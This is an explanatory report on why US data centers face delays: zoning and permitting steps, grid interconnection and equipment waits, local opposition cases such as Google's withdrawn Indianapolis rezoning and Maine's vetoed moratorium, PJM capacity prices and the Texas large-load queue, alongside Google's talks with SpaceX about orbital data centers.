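# Local opposition, grid limits and Google's 2026 plans for data centers in orbit

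## What a data center needs, on the ground and in orbit

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was in talks with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, about launching data centers into orbit. To Vima republished the story as *SpaceX and Google are in talks to launch data centers in orbit*. Coverage of the talks also reported that about seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their community and that about half of the US data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, discussed computing in space directly after power shortages, late components and protests. Both figures need checking, and Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute the second in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

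A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run AI models, websites, cloud storage and other online services. It also has cooling equipment, batteries and diesel generators that take over when the grid fails, and often an electrical substation. A few companies, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, build on the largest scale, and the industry calls them hyperscalers.

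People in the industry measure the size of a data center by the power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Floor area is a poor measure because a rack of AI chips can draw many times as much electricity as a rack of older servers. Power also determines the size of everything around the computers, because the utility has to deliver the electricity and the cooling plant has to remove the heat that nearly all of it turns into.

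The average data center was 25 MW in 2020, while those that entered service in 2025 averaged nearly 80 MW, according to federal figures cited by Juriga and Ray in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (2026). They classify sites of 100 MW or more as "hyperscale". The builders' trade group AGC puts large campuses at 200 MW to more than 1 GW in *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*. All US data centers together drew about 31 GW in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

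A gigawatt is easier to picture as a number of homes. Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a data center that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. According to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025), the average residential customer used 865 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2024, which makes 10,380 kWh a year.

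8,760,000,000 kWh ÷ 10,380 kWh per home ≈ 844,000 homes

The number of homes that use as much power as a data center varies by state, though. By the state averages in EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a gigawatt matches the use of about 707,000 homes in Virginia and 1.45 million in California. The number also depends on how much of its capacity the data center uses. AGC puts the load factor of large campuses, meaning their average draw as a share of their own peak, above 90%. Goldman Sachs assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity, which would lower the earlier estimate to about 590,000 homes. Both can be right, since a site may run very steadily at well below its capacity.

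That gap can be wide, as in Virginia. The data centers served by the utility Dominion Energy had a combined peak demand of 4 GW in 2025, while their signed service contracts with Dominion came to 9.8 GW, according to a January 2026 letter to the regional grid operator from the director of Dominion's data center practice (Blackwell, 2026). Part of the difference is that customers fill their buildings gradually. An announced gigawatt is best read as a maximum that a site may take years to approach.

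### From land to first power

According to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), "No single agency approves a data center." AGC describes a similar division of approvals nationally. Cities and counties, state agencies, utilities and sometimes federal agencies each decide part of the approval. Many of the reviews overlap, so adding the times below would overstate the total.

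A developer must first buy a site or take an option on it, and the owner or a rival bidder can block the deal. Dominion Energy's *Data Center Requests* says that power comes sooner to sites near existing transmission lines and substations, and later to dense residential and urban areas. Dominion also requires site control and an engineered site plan before it will start a detailed study, so a developer with only an idea for a location cannot join its engineering queue.

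The developer then needs permission to put a data center on that land. Local zoning rules list the uses that each district allows. If data centers are on the list, planning staff check the project against existing standards, and in Utah this review generally involves no public hearing. If data centers are not on the list, the developer has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit. A rezoning is a vote by the local government to change what an owner may build there. The Code of Virginia defines a special permit as permission for a use that the district otherwise bars.

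Rezoning gives neighbors their best chance to block a data center, because it requires a public hearing and the officials who vote on it can refuse. Stafford County, Virginia, gives its board up to 12 months to decide, according to the ordinance text in Zoneomics' *Conditional Zoning*. State law can add requirements. For a site expected to need 100 MW or more, the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) requires a study of the site's noise at homes and schools within 500 feet before a locality can approve a rezoning or special permit. The utility must also tell the locality which substations and what transmission voltage the site will need.

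Even after a county approves a data center, a court can overturn the approval. The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan for up to 37 data centers on about 2,000 acres beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia. The county approved the zoning, but residents and a preservation trust sued. In March 2026, the state's Court of Appeals upheld a ruling that voided the approval. Juriga and Ray report that both developers have since given up.

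Data centers need air permits mainly because of their backup diesel generators. Federal rules require a company to get a permit before it builds a new source of pollution (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*, 2026). Projects with emissions below certain thresholds qualify for a "minor source" permit, which is quicker, and S&P Global notes that data centers often rely on these. In places that already fail federal air standards, such as much of California, a hyperscaler's fleet of generators can be too large to qualify. The company then needs a major-source permit and may have to buy scarce emissions offsets. Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* warns that air permitting often takes longer than local approval, and that developers who buy land and start work first can badly misjudge their risk.

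The state air agency can refuse or delay the permit, and opponents can contest it. Utah allows at least 30 days for public comment on a draft permit, and some developers must first monitor the air at the site, which can add about a year. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting companies begin some site work earlier. It also proposed dropping the federal requirement that states hold public hearings on minor permits.

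Water is often simpler. A Utah project that buys from an existing supplier usually needs no direct review by the state's water-rights office. A project that applies for its own water right faces a 20-day protest period, and a permit to discharge directly into a river or groundwater generally involves at least 30 days of public comment.

Meanwhile the utility has to do a load study to find out what it would take to serve the site. At Dominion, the customer puts down $250,000 and waits 9 to 12 months to learn what equipment the connection needs, what it will cost and roughly when power could flow. Below 50 MW, Dominion can often use its existing local lines and finish the project in one to two years. Above that, it will most likely have to extend a transmission line and build a substation. The customer can withdraw after the study, so a late date or a high price can end a project that no one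 has refused.

The studies are one part of interconnection, which covers everything needed to connect a new user or power plant to the grid, including contracts and equipment. Once Dominion finishes its study, the customer has 90 days to request a construction agreement and another 90 to sign it, or the project is canceled. The signed agreement is binding. It reserves capacity on the system and makes the customer liable for whatever the utility has spent if the data center never opens. State regulators may have to review the contract for a very large user, and the utility has to obtain a right-of-way for any new line, which gives landowners along the route some power to delay the work.

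The next step is to order heavy electrical equipment. Transformers lower the voltage of a transmission line to a level the buildings can use. Switchgear, a bank of breakers and switches, isolates a circuit when something fails. Dominion collects deposits before it orders items with long delivery times and refunds them when the power comes on, typically three years after the order. Those three years include work on the connection as well as the wait for parts, so manufacturing takes less time than that. The schedule at this stage depends mostly on manufacturers, and Dominion attributes its current timelines to supply delays across the industry.

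Goldman Sachs estimates that the data center itself takes 18 to 24 months to build once the permits are in hand, and heavy spending might cut that to a year. Shortages of labor and parts are the most common causes of delay. Local building and fire officials inspect the work and can withhold permission to occupy the building.

A data center first receives power after the customer signs a final service agreement and the utility installs the meter. This first supply is usually a fraction of the full amount. Dominion typically provides enough temporary power to test the equipment and run the first machines while it finishes the permanent connection.

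Dominion's study, its contract windows and the three years after the equipment order add up to about four years for a grid connection. Axios (2024) reported that Dominion's largest new connections, which used to take three to four years, could take seven. AGC gives a national range of two to five years or more. Boston Consulting Group, which Juriga and Ray quote, estimates four to eight years for studies and grid upgrades, and two to three for developing the data center. Some variation is expected because these estimates cover different regions and different amounts of new line, but in most of them connecting a data center takes longer than building it.

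Some developers respond by generating power on site with gas turbines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries, so that the data center needs little or nothing from the grid. EPA (2026) calls a plant with no link to the public grid "islanded" and stated in July that its Acid Rain Program does not cover such plants. A fully islanded site no longer depends on the utility's study and contract. But a gas plant that runs all year pollutes much more than a backup generator, so the air permit is likely to be harder to get, and the developer still needs zoning approval.

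### The same computers on satellites

An orbital data center puts the computers on satellites and powers them with solar panels. In Google's version, Project Suncatcher, a tightly grouped array of satellites in low Earth orbit would share the computing, according to Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers*. A satellite whose orbit follows the line between day and night stays in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs far less energy storage than a solar farm on the ground. The panels have to be big, and those on SpaceX's first planned model would span roughly 180 meters (Michigan Public, 2026).

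Unlike a data center on Earth, a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it as infrared light, because space, though cold, has no air or water to carry the heat away. Fluid in pipes takes heat from the chips to large flat radiators, which emit it into space. More computing requires larger solar panels and larger radiators, since nearly all the electricity the panels supply becomes heat.

Laser links between satellites replace the fiber-optic cables used inside a building. Chips working together on one AI model exchange huge amounts of data, and a laser beam spreads out as it travels, so it helps to fly the satellites close together. Other laser or radio links connect the satellites to ground stations. Workers assemble the satellites in a factory, and rockets carry them to orbit.

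Putting a data center in orbit eliminates most of the steps between acquiring land and first power. The computers don't need a site on the ground, so the developer doesn't have to seek rezoning or face neighbors at a hearing. They also don't need water rights or diesel generators. Because they draw no power from the grid, the developer avoids the load study, the interconnection agreement and the need for the utility's transformers and switchgear. The developer still has to get chips and have the satellites built. The ground stations also need land and power, though far less than a data center does.

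Data centers in orbit also need regulatory approval and face objections. SpaceX needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, and it has applied to launch a million satellites, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The astronomer Samantha Lawler told Scientific American that she is wary of enormous solar arrays because some observers use the twilight sky to look for asteroids near Earth. She also said she fears more debris.

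To put data centers in orbit, a hyperscaler would have to wait for a launch company, much as it waits for a utility on the ground. SpaceX, the leading commercial launch company, plans orbital data centers of its own. Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* notes that SpaceX's main rivals in satellite internet already depend on its rockets, and that companies wanting to compute in space could end up in the same position. Google was also talking to other launch companies in May, according to one of the Journal's sources.

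## Local opposition to data centers, 2023 to May 2026

A data center in orbit would avoid local rezoning fights. In 2023 these fights were mostly small and separate, and a typical one involved one project, one local board and a group of neighbors who organized on social media. In June of that year, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

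In Virginia, where data centers were already common, conservation groups, environmental groups and homeowners' associations founded the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023. The coalition eventually coordinated 41 organizations. In Warrenton, Virginia, more than 500 people attended a 2023 council meeting about a data center that Amazon wanted to build. By November 2024, voters had replaced every council member who had supported it.

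*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the disputes spread as developers moved beyond established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural communities. Residents and officials there had little experience of projects this large, and hearings became heated. By early 2026 some groups were forming on rumors alone, before a developer had filed anything. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP backed a national coalition of 500 groups. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund the national organizations, but Rogelberg reports that experts see little evidence for this.

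Opposition came from both parties. Data Center Watch reviewed public statements by elected officials in districts with large proposed projects. Of the officials who opposed a project, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Most large projects were in Republican-leaning states, so the figures don't show that Republicans were more hostile. Republicans more often objected to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental damage, while people in both parties worried about the grid.

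### The count of blocked and delayed projects

Most figures for the scale of the opposition come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, which Fortune (2026) describes as an AI security consultancy. 10a Labs does research for AI companies and US technology firms, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025), and uses both large language models and human analysts to compile the figures from local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

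Data Center Watch publishes its headline totals for free and sells the details. The full version of its *Q2 2025 Update* costs $2,500. Its first report listed every project it counted, but the project data for the second half of 2025 and early 2026 are in paid reports, which makes those totals harder to check.

The table combines Data Center Watch's published totals with figures that its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, gave to Fortune. The row for all of 2025 includes the second quarter and overlaps with the first report.

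| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |

Both values for 2025 appear on one page, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. The last row comes from a report published in June 2026, so coverage of Google's talks with SpaceX in May could not have used it.

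A project is "blocked" in this count if development has definitively stopped because local authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew in response to local opposition. It is "delayed" if opposition, a long review, a temporary refusal or a lawsuit has disrupted the original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Of the first $64 billion, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed.

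A few very large projects account for most of those sums. A project that the developer Tract planned west of Phoenix made up $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected, then announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so the original stayed on the blocked list. The Digital Gateway in Virginia made up $24.7 billion of the $46 billion in delays and eventually collapsed.

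Some of the delays were short. A data center in Santa Clara, California, was delayed five months before the city council approved it. The first report also warns against attributing delays to opposition alone, because regulation, power supply and the market affect the same projects.

In the second quarter of 2025, 66% of the protested projects that Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* tracked were blocked or delayed. This rate excludes data centers that drew no opposition.

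Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* describes opposition in the first three months of 2026 as roughly matching the scale of all of 2025, with more projects but a lower total value. The average project value fell from about $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to about $1.7 billion in early 2026, which suggests that opposition had reached smaller projects. Part of the growth in the number of opposition groups may come from a wider search, since the first report covered only the 28 states where hyperscalers were planning sites above 50 MW. But a wider search is unlikely to explain why the number doubled between December 2025 and March 2026, because the count already reached 42 states in December.

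### Google's rezoning request in Indianapolis

In March 2025 a company called Deep Meadow Ventures asked Indianapolis to rezone 468 acres of farmland in Franklin Township, on the city's southeast side, for a data center campus that could take up to a decade to build (Mirror Indy, 2025). The plan called for up to four buildings and about 50 jobs, with minimum salaries of around $100,000. The campus would have needed 2 to 3 million gallons of water a day, according to Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025).

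The people behind Deep Meadow Ventures stayed anonymous for months, until the company's lawyer, Joseph Calderon, announced at a public meeting on August 20 that Google had created it. The city's Metropolitan Development Commission voted 8–1 that day to advance the rezoning. City staff had recommended approval on the condition that the utilities could meet the site's needs. Mirror Indy reports that they also recommended ten years of property tax cuts.

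Neighbors had formed a group called Protect Franklin Township. They feared higher electric bills, heavy water use, pollution and noise, and they thought the campus offered little in return. Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican councilor for the area, pointed out that two manufacturers had recently brought about 500 jobs to the township on a fraction of the land. He also worried that the data center would use so much power that other development would have to go elsewhere.

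Secrecy added to the neighbors' anger. WFYI's *Google's Indianapolis data center plan advances over neighbors' objections* (2025) quotes Julie Goldsberry, who lived less than half a mile from the site, complaining to the commission of "NDAs, long waits or no response at all to our questions." An NDA, or nondisclosure agreement, is a contract to keep information confidential.

The elected City-County Council can "call down" a rezoning and vote on it whatever the commission decides, so the commission's vote was not final. The city required the two sides to meet with a mediator before the council voted. They talked for 90 minutes on September 17 but did not reach an agreement. Brittany York, who represented the residents, told Mirror Indy that the basic problem was having a data center in that location, which left Google few concessions to offer.

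Google won over the superintendent of the township's schools. He had signed a letter against the project in August, but days before the vote he told families that he now supported it because of the property taxes it would bring. But an online petition against the project had more than 7,600 signatures, and most of the council was opposed. Fifteen votes would defeat the rezoning, and 17 councilors from both parties had said they were against it. Only one had publicly supported it. Some councilors also resented how the city's development officials had handled the deal. One of them, Derek Cahill, told Mirror Indy that the officials had regarded the council as "more of just a rubber stamp."

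Hundreds of people came to the council meeting on September 22 and filled two overflow rooms. Shortly before the expected vote, Calderon announced that Google was withdrawing.

Google did not give a reason for withdrawing at the time. *From GTNA* (Filler, 2025), a message from the neighborhood association posted by a local organizer, credited the crowd. According to the message, Google had five lawyers ready to argue its case and gave up when they saw the turnout. But the 17 councilors had declared their opposition before that evening, so Google would probably have lost anyway. Google also had a reason to avoid the vote, because after a rejection it would have had to wait a year to file again, while a withdrawal barred new zoning petitions for the site for only three months.

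The land kept its existing zoning. The association expected Google or another developer to propose a new project there once the three months were over. Google was already building a data center elsewhere in Indiana, in Fort Wayne, according to WFYI's *Google backs down from proposed data center after months of community pushback* (2025).

In a second Indianapolis case, Sabey Data Centers, a Seattle developer, wanted to build on about 130 acres in Decatur Township, in the southwest of the city. It asked for a variance, an exception to the existing zoning. The council cannot call down a variance, so residents lost their best chance of a veto. WFYI's *As developers make their case, Decatur Township residents still stand opposed* (2025) reports that residents saw the request as a way around the vote that had stopped Google. The commission approved the project in March 2026, and opponents told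 Mirror Indy (2026) that they planned to go to court. Sabey also had the support of the district's councilor and of construction unions, so the choice of procedure may not fully explain the approval.

### How residents stop a project

Developers withdrew four of the six projects that Data Center Watch first listed as blocked. A hearing therefore matters even if no vote follows. Residents use it to show officials how many voters object, officials start to announce their positions, and the developer can then work out whether the project has enough votes. One Virginia developer withdrew a $400 million project in July 2024, before the planning commission had held its hearing.

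Petitions quickly show officials how many people care about a rezoning, though they have no legal force over it. In Urbana, Ohio, residents gathered more than 4,000 online signatures in two weeks, according to WYSU (2026), and local officials passed a moratorium. Opponents also go door to door, hand out shirts and put up yard signs. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate company JLL, told Fortune that he had seen such efforts in seven or eight of his recent deals.

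Local officials can refuse a single project, as the borough council of Archbald, Pennsylvania, did in a 5–0 vote in March 2026. They can also change their zoning rules, as Peculiar, Missouri, did in October 2024 when it removed data centers from its ordinance, ending a $1.5 billion proposal.

Sometimes a developer responds to opposition by scaling back its plan. In March 2025, Western Hospitality Partners proposed a 600 MW complex on 267 acres of farmland in Oldham County, Kentucky. By June, it had moved the project to another site and made it substantially smaller because of local resistance, Louisville Public Media (2025) reports.

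Opponents can still sue after officials approve a project. They did so over the Digital Gateway, which Prince William County had approved after a public hearing of about 27 hours. One judge dismissed a challenge in October 2024, but another voided the rezonings in August 2025. The appeals court upheld that ruling because the county had not met the legal requirements for public notice, according to Potomac Local (2026). Opponents defeated the $24.7 billion project without having to prove it would be noisy or strain the grid. The law firm Williams Mullen warns that challengers in major land disputes will often be able to show they have the right to sue.

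None of these methods is certain to work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later.

### What developers offer in reply

Residents often worry about their power bills, because a utility that builds lines and power plants for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers. Developers increasingly offer to pay such costs. MPR News (2026) reports that Google agreed to help fund 300 MW of new wind power and 400 MW of battery storage for a data center it wants to build in Hermantown, Minnesota. In March 2026, South Dakota's governor signed two laws that require large data centers to cover infrastructure costs.

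Paying for a data center's power does not resolve objections to its location, size or tax breaks. Google's site in Hermantown is surrounded by homes and forest and lies near trout streams. In May 2026, opponents told the city council that this was the wrong place for buildings the size of five football fields, and that Google did not need a tax break. After three hours of comments, the council unanimously postponed its vote on the tax and development agreements. MPR News reports that some councilors doubted whether they could legally approve the agreements while two lawsuits and an environmental review were pending.

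Tax revenue, particularly for schools, is probably the developers' strongest argument, as the superintendent's change of mind in Indianapolis shows. The argument is weaker when the developer also asks for a tax break. According to Data Center Watch, disputes over tax breaks contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota in 2025.

Data center construction employs many people for a few years, and building unions supported both Sabey's project and Google's in Minnesota. But the finished buildings need few workers for their size. Google's 50 jobs in Indianapolis came to about one for every nine acres.

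Some places are eager for a data center, especially where it would replace an employer that has left. One such town determined the outcome of the first statewide moratorium bill to pass a legislature.

### The first moratoriums

Local governments use moratoriums, which are temporary legal freezes on approving or building data centers, to gain time to write zoning rules. Oldham County advanced a 150-day moratorium in April 2025, during the dispute over the 600 MW complex. Apex, North Carolina, moved toward a one-year freeze in March 2026 after a developer withdrew a large proposal there. By mid-May, Prince George's County, Maryland, had fully paused data center development, according to Lichtenberg.

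State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, by Data Center Watch's count.

Maine's bill, LD 307, went furthest in that period. It would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, and set up a 13-member council to study where data centers should go. The House passed the bill 79–62 and the Senate 21–13 on April 14, 2026.

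Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307, Maine's proposed moratorium on large data centers, on April 24, 2026. In her veto letter, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), she wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and power prices in other states. But she said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base. The project's developers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. The same day, Mills signed a law barring data centers from the state's business tax incentives (Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

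Accounts of what happened to the bill differ. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) came out before the veto, and its headline alone could easily leave readers thinking that Maine had a moratorium. Lichtenberg wrote on May 18 that the bill was still on the governor's desk. Data Center Watch's report on early 2026 puts Maine "within one House vote" of a statewide ban.

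On April 29 the House voted 72–65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the 92 needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Data Center Watch's phrase is therefore wrong if it means the vote of a single member. The bill's history in LegiScan's *ME LD307* marks it as dead that day. Kail, in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*, also reports that the Senate voted 20–11 to sustain the veto. The bill's history does not list that vote, but the House vote was enough to kill the bill. Maine therefore had no moratorium, and the project in Jay could go ahead.

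### The losses compared with total spending

Lichtenberg put blocked projects at 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending by the largest technology companies. He does not show the calculation, but he cites a forecast by the credit rating agency Moody's that six companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, would spend $785 billion in 2026. The range matches two of Data Center Watch's totals:

$64 billion ÷ $785 billion ≈ 8%

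$156 billion ÷ $785 billion ≈ 20%

If he got the range that way, it overstates what the companies lost, because both totals include delayed projects. Data Center Watch's first report classed $18 billion of projects as blocked, which is only about 2% of $785 billion. A project's announced value may also cover many years of spending, and some developers on the list are not among the six companies.

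On the other hand, the totals leave out projects with no published value, and the pace was rising. The $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 is about 17% of the same $785 billion. Lichtenberg reports that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If those figures are comparable with Data Center Watch's, most of the 75 projects it counted that quarter were delayed and could still go ahead.

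Lichtenberg writes that a refused permit is "a routing problem, not a stop sign" for a company that can choose among many sites. Moody's considered the shortage of chips a more pressing limit than local opposition, and it raised its spending forecasts in May 2026 despite the protests. Delays can still be expensive. The three largest hyperscalers had committed to $379 billion in leases that had not yet begun, and those leases are based on particular sites opening on time.

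## Limits of the power grid, 2023 to May 2026

A data center that wins rezoning still needs electricity. News reports often attribute shortages to "power constraints", a phrase that covers four problems: too few power plants to meet peak demand, too few transmission lines, slow connection studies and scarce equipment. Fixing one may do little for the others. For example, a developer that generates its own power no longer depends on the utility's lines but may wait years for turbines.

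### Generation, transmission, studies and equipment

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Many power plants stand idle for much of the rest of the year. A data center runs around the clock, so it adds to demand at the peak too. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centers made up 4.1% of US peak summer demand in 2025 and will make up 8.5% in 2027.

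Goldman Sachs expects power supplies to tighten only slightly in Texas and Georgia, where many new power plants are on the way, but sees elevated risks to reliability in the mid-Atlantic. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM Capacity Auction Signals Higher Electricity Costs in 2026* (2025).

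In December 2025 PJM held an auction to secure enough generating capacity for the year starting in June 2027, but it fell 6,623 MW short, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). Forecast peak demand had risen by about 5,250 MW since the previous auction, mostly because of very large new users, while new power plants and upgrades to old ones added only 774 MW. PJM still secured a 14.8% reserve, so blackouts aren't certain, but it aims for 20%, enough to limit shortages to about one day in ten years.

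A region can also have enough power plants but too few lines to bring their electricity to a data center. PJM limits how much capacity each zone can count on importing from its neighbors. A delay to the 500-kilovolt Chanceford–Doubs line significantly affected those limits in several zones, including Dominion's. New lines take a long time to build, and Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that the wait for a grid connection is 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

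Connection studies can be slow even where there is room on the lines. In Texas, engineers used to study large projects one at a time, and a finished study did not reserve any capacity. If another project then affected the same part of the network, the engineers had to redo the studies for every affected project that had not yet connected. The chief executive of the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), told state senators that these repeated studies could delay a project by years (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). ERCOT's solution is to study all new requests together about every six months and reserve capacity for the projects in each batch.

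The fourth problem is slow delivery of equipment. Transformers took 24 to 30 months to deliver before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to Sightline Climate data that Yiru Zhou cites in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that waits have stabilized somewhat, although most critical equipment still takes more than a year.

One missing part can delay a whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote waits of three to five years for one leading brand's bushings, or insulated connectors. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for three to four years. New factories will help only slowly. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

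Companies with enough money can partly avoid the wait. Hyperscalers order transformers and switchgear well before construction starts, and some manufacturers of on-site power systems want 10% to 15% of the price in advance to hold a place in line. Buyers have also turned to China. Zhou reports that US imports of Chinese high-power transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025.

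### The large-load queue in Texas

A large-load queue is the list of very large power users that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. ERCOT's queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), presented to ERCOT's board in April, shows that the queue had reached about 410 GW by March 26, 2026, with data centers making up about 87% of it.

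The highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is about 85 GW.

410 GW ÷ 85 GW ≈ 4.8

Data centers alone accounted for about 357 GW of the queue, more than 11 times what all US data centers drew in 2025. ERCOT had approved only 9,042 MW of large loads to receive power by March 2026, and 3,883 MW was in operation, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker that draws on ERCOT's reports. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the operating figure adds up each project's own peak demand. Those peaks did not all come at once, so the figure overstates how much the projects drew at any one time.

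Much of the queue is phantom load, meaning requested power that probably no one will use. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions but build only at the best site. Other applicants are landowners or new developers who hope to attract a customer once they have a place in the queue. Many have no financing and have ordered no equipment.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of the Texas requests are for phantom data centers, which would leave about 100 GW. Later figures from ERCOT (2026) allow a rough check. By July 28, about 205 GW had the earlier studies needed to enter the first batch, while 315 projects totaling 274 GW had no qualifying study. A study shows only that engineers have examined a project, so developers may never build much of the 205 GW either.

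The same pattern appears nationally. Munis (2026), in *‘A bend in the trajectory’*, reports that the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie estimate US developers had 241 GW of data centers planned at the end of 2025, with only a third of the projects under active development. Phantom load still does harm. Under the old Texas process, a speculative request could force engineers to repeat the study of a real one. Phantom load also makes it hard to judge how many power plants and lines a region needs.

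### How Senate Bill 6 filters requests

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, makes it harder for projects that may never be built to hold a place in the grid connection queue. A large user must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and prove that it owns or leases its site or has another legal interest in it. It must also commit money toward the transmission equipment it would need. According to Weil's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Colocation Rules for Data Centers*, these requirements are meant to reduce speculative requests.

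To identify duplicates, the law also requires applicants to disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. That wouldn't reveal requests in other states, such as those from a developer comparing a site in Texas with one in Ohio. To limit peak demand, a separate provision lets ERCOT tell large users with enough backup generation to either run it or reduce their draw during a grid emergency.

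For a 1 GW data center, the minimum study fee is only $100 per megawatt, which is unlikely to deter a developer with serious backers. The financial commitment matters much more, because a rule that the state's utility commission proposed in March 2026 would require developers to post security of $50,000 per megawatt.

$50,000 per MW × 1,000 MW = $50 million

Vegas told the senators that only 20% of the security would be refundable at the first stage, and that it would become a nonrefundable fee once the developer signed a full interconnection agreement. Another Texas rule, in effect since March 2026, will eventually limit the large users included in the state's demand forecasts to those that have signed such an agreement.

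Knuhtsen and colleagues write that speculative filings began to slow after Senate Bill 6. ERCOT's totals don't show this clearly. Cancellations reduced the queue slightly in February and early March, but over the first quarter of 2026 it grew by 178 GW, with 198 new requests. Developers may have hurried to apply before the batch process began, and the $50,000 rule was still a proposal. The law's effect is therefore more likely to appear in how many projects qualify for a connection than in how many apply. In August the governor ordered ERCOT to verify data center requests before advancing them.

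### Capacity prices and household bills

The shortage of generation raises household bills in the PJM region largely through PJM's capacity auctions. Owners of power plants commit to being available in a future year, which runs from June to May, and PJM pays them a set price per megawatt per day. The companies that supply homes and businesses are charged for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers. When demand comes close to supply, PJM has to accept more expensive offers. Because all accepted plants in a zone receive the same price, a small shortage can raise the cost of all the capacity bought there.

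The auction report gives these results for the region:

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |

The last two prices were the highest that PJM's rules allowed. The cap resulted from an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Without it, the auction for 2026 would have cost $3.2 billion more, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Prices stayed high in the following auction, which cleared at $325, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

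Spreading the totals over everyone in the region gives a sense of scale:

$2.2 billion ÷ 67 million people ≈ $33 per person a year

$16.4 billion ÷ 67 million people ≈ $245 per person a year

These figures overstate what households pay, because businesses bear much of the cost. PJM also cautions that suppliers don't pay the auction price for power they get from their own plants or advance contracts. The increase takes effect in stages. The price was still $269.92 in May 2026, and the $333.44 price does not apply until June 2027.

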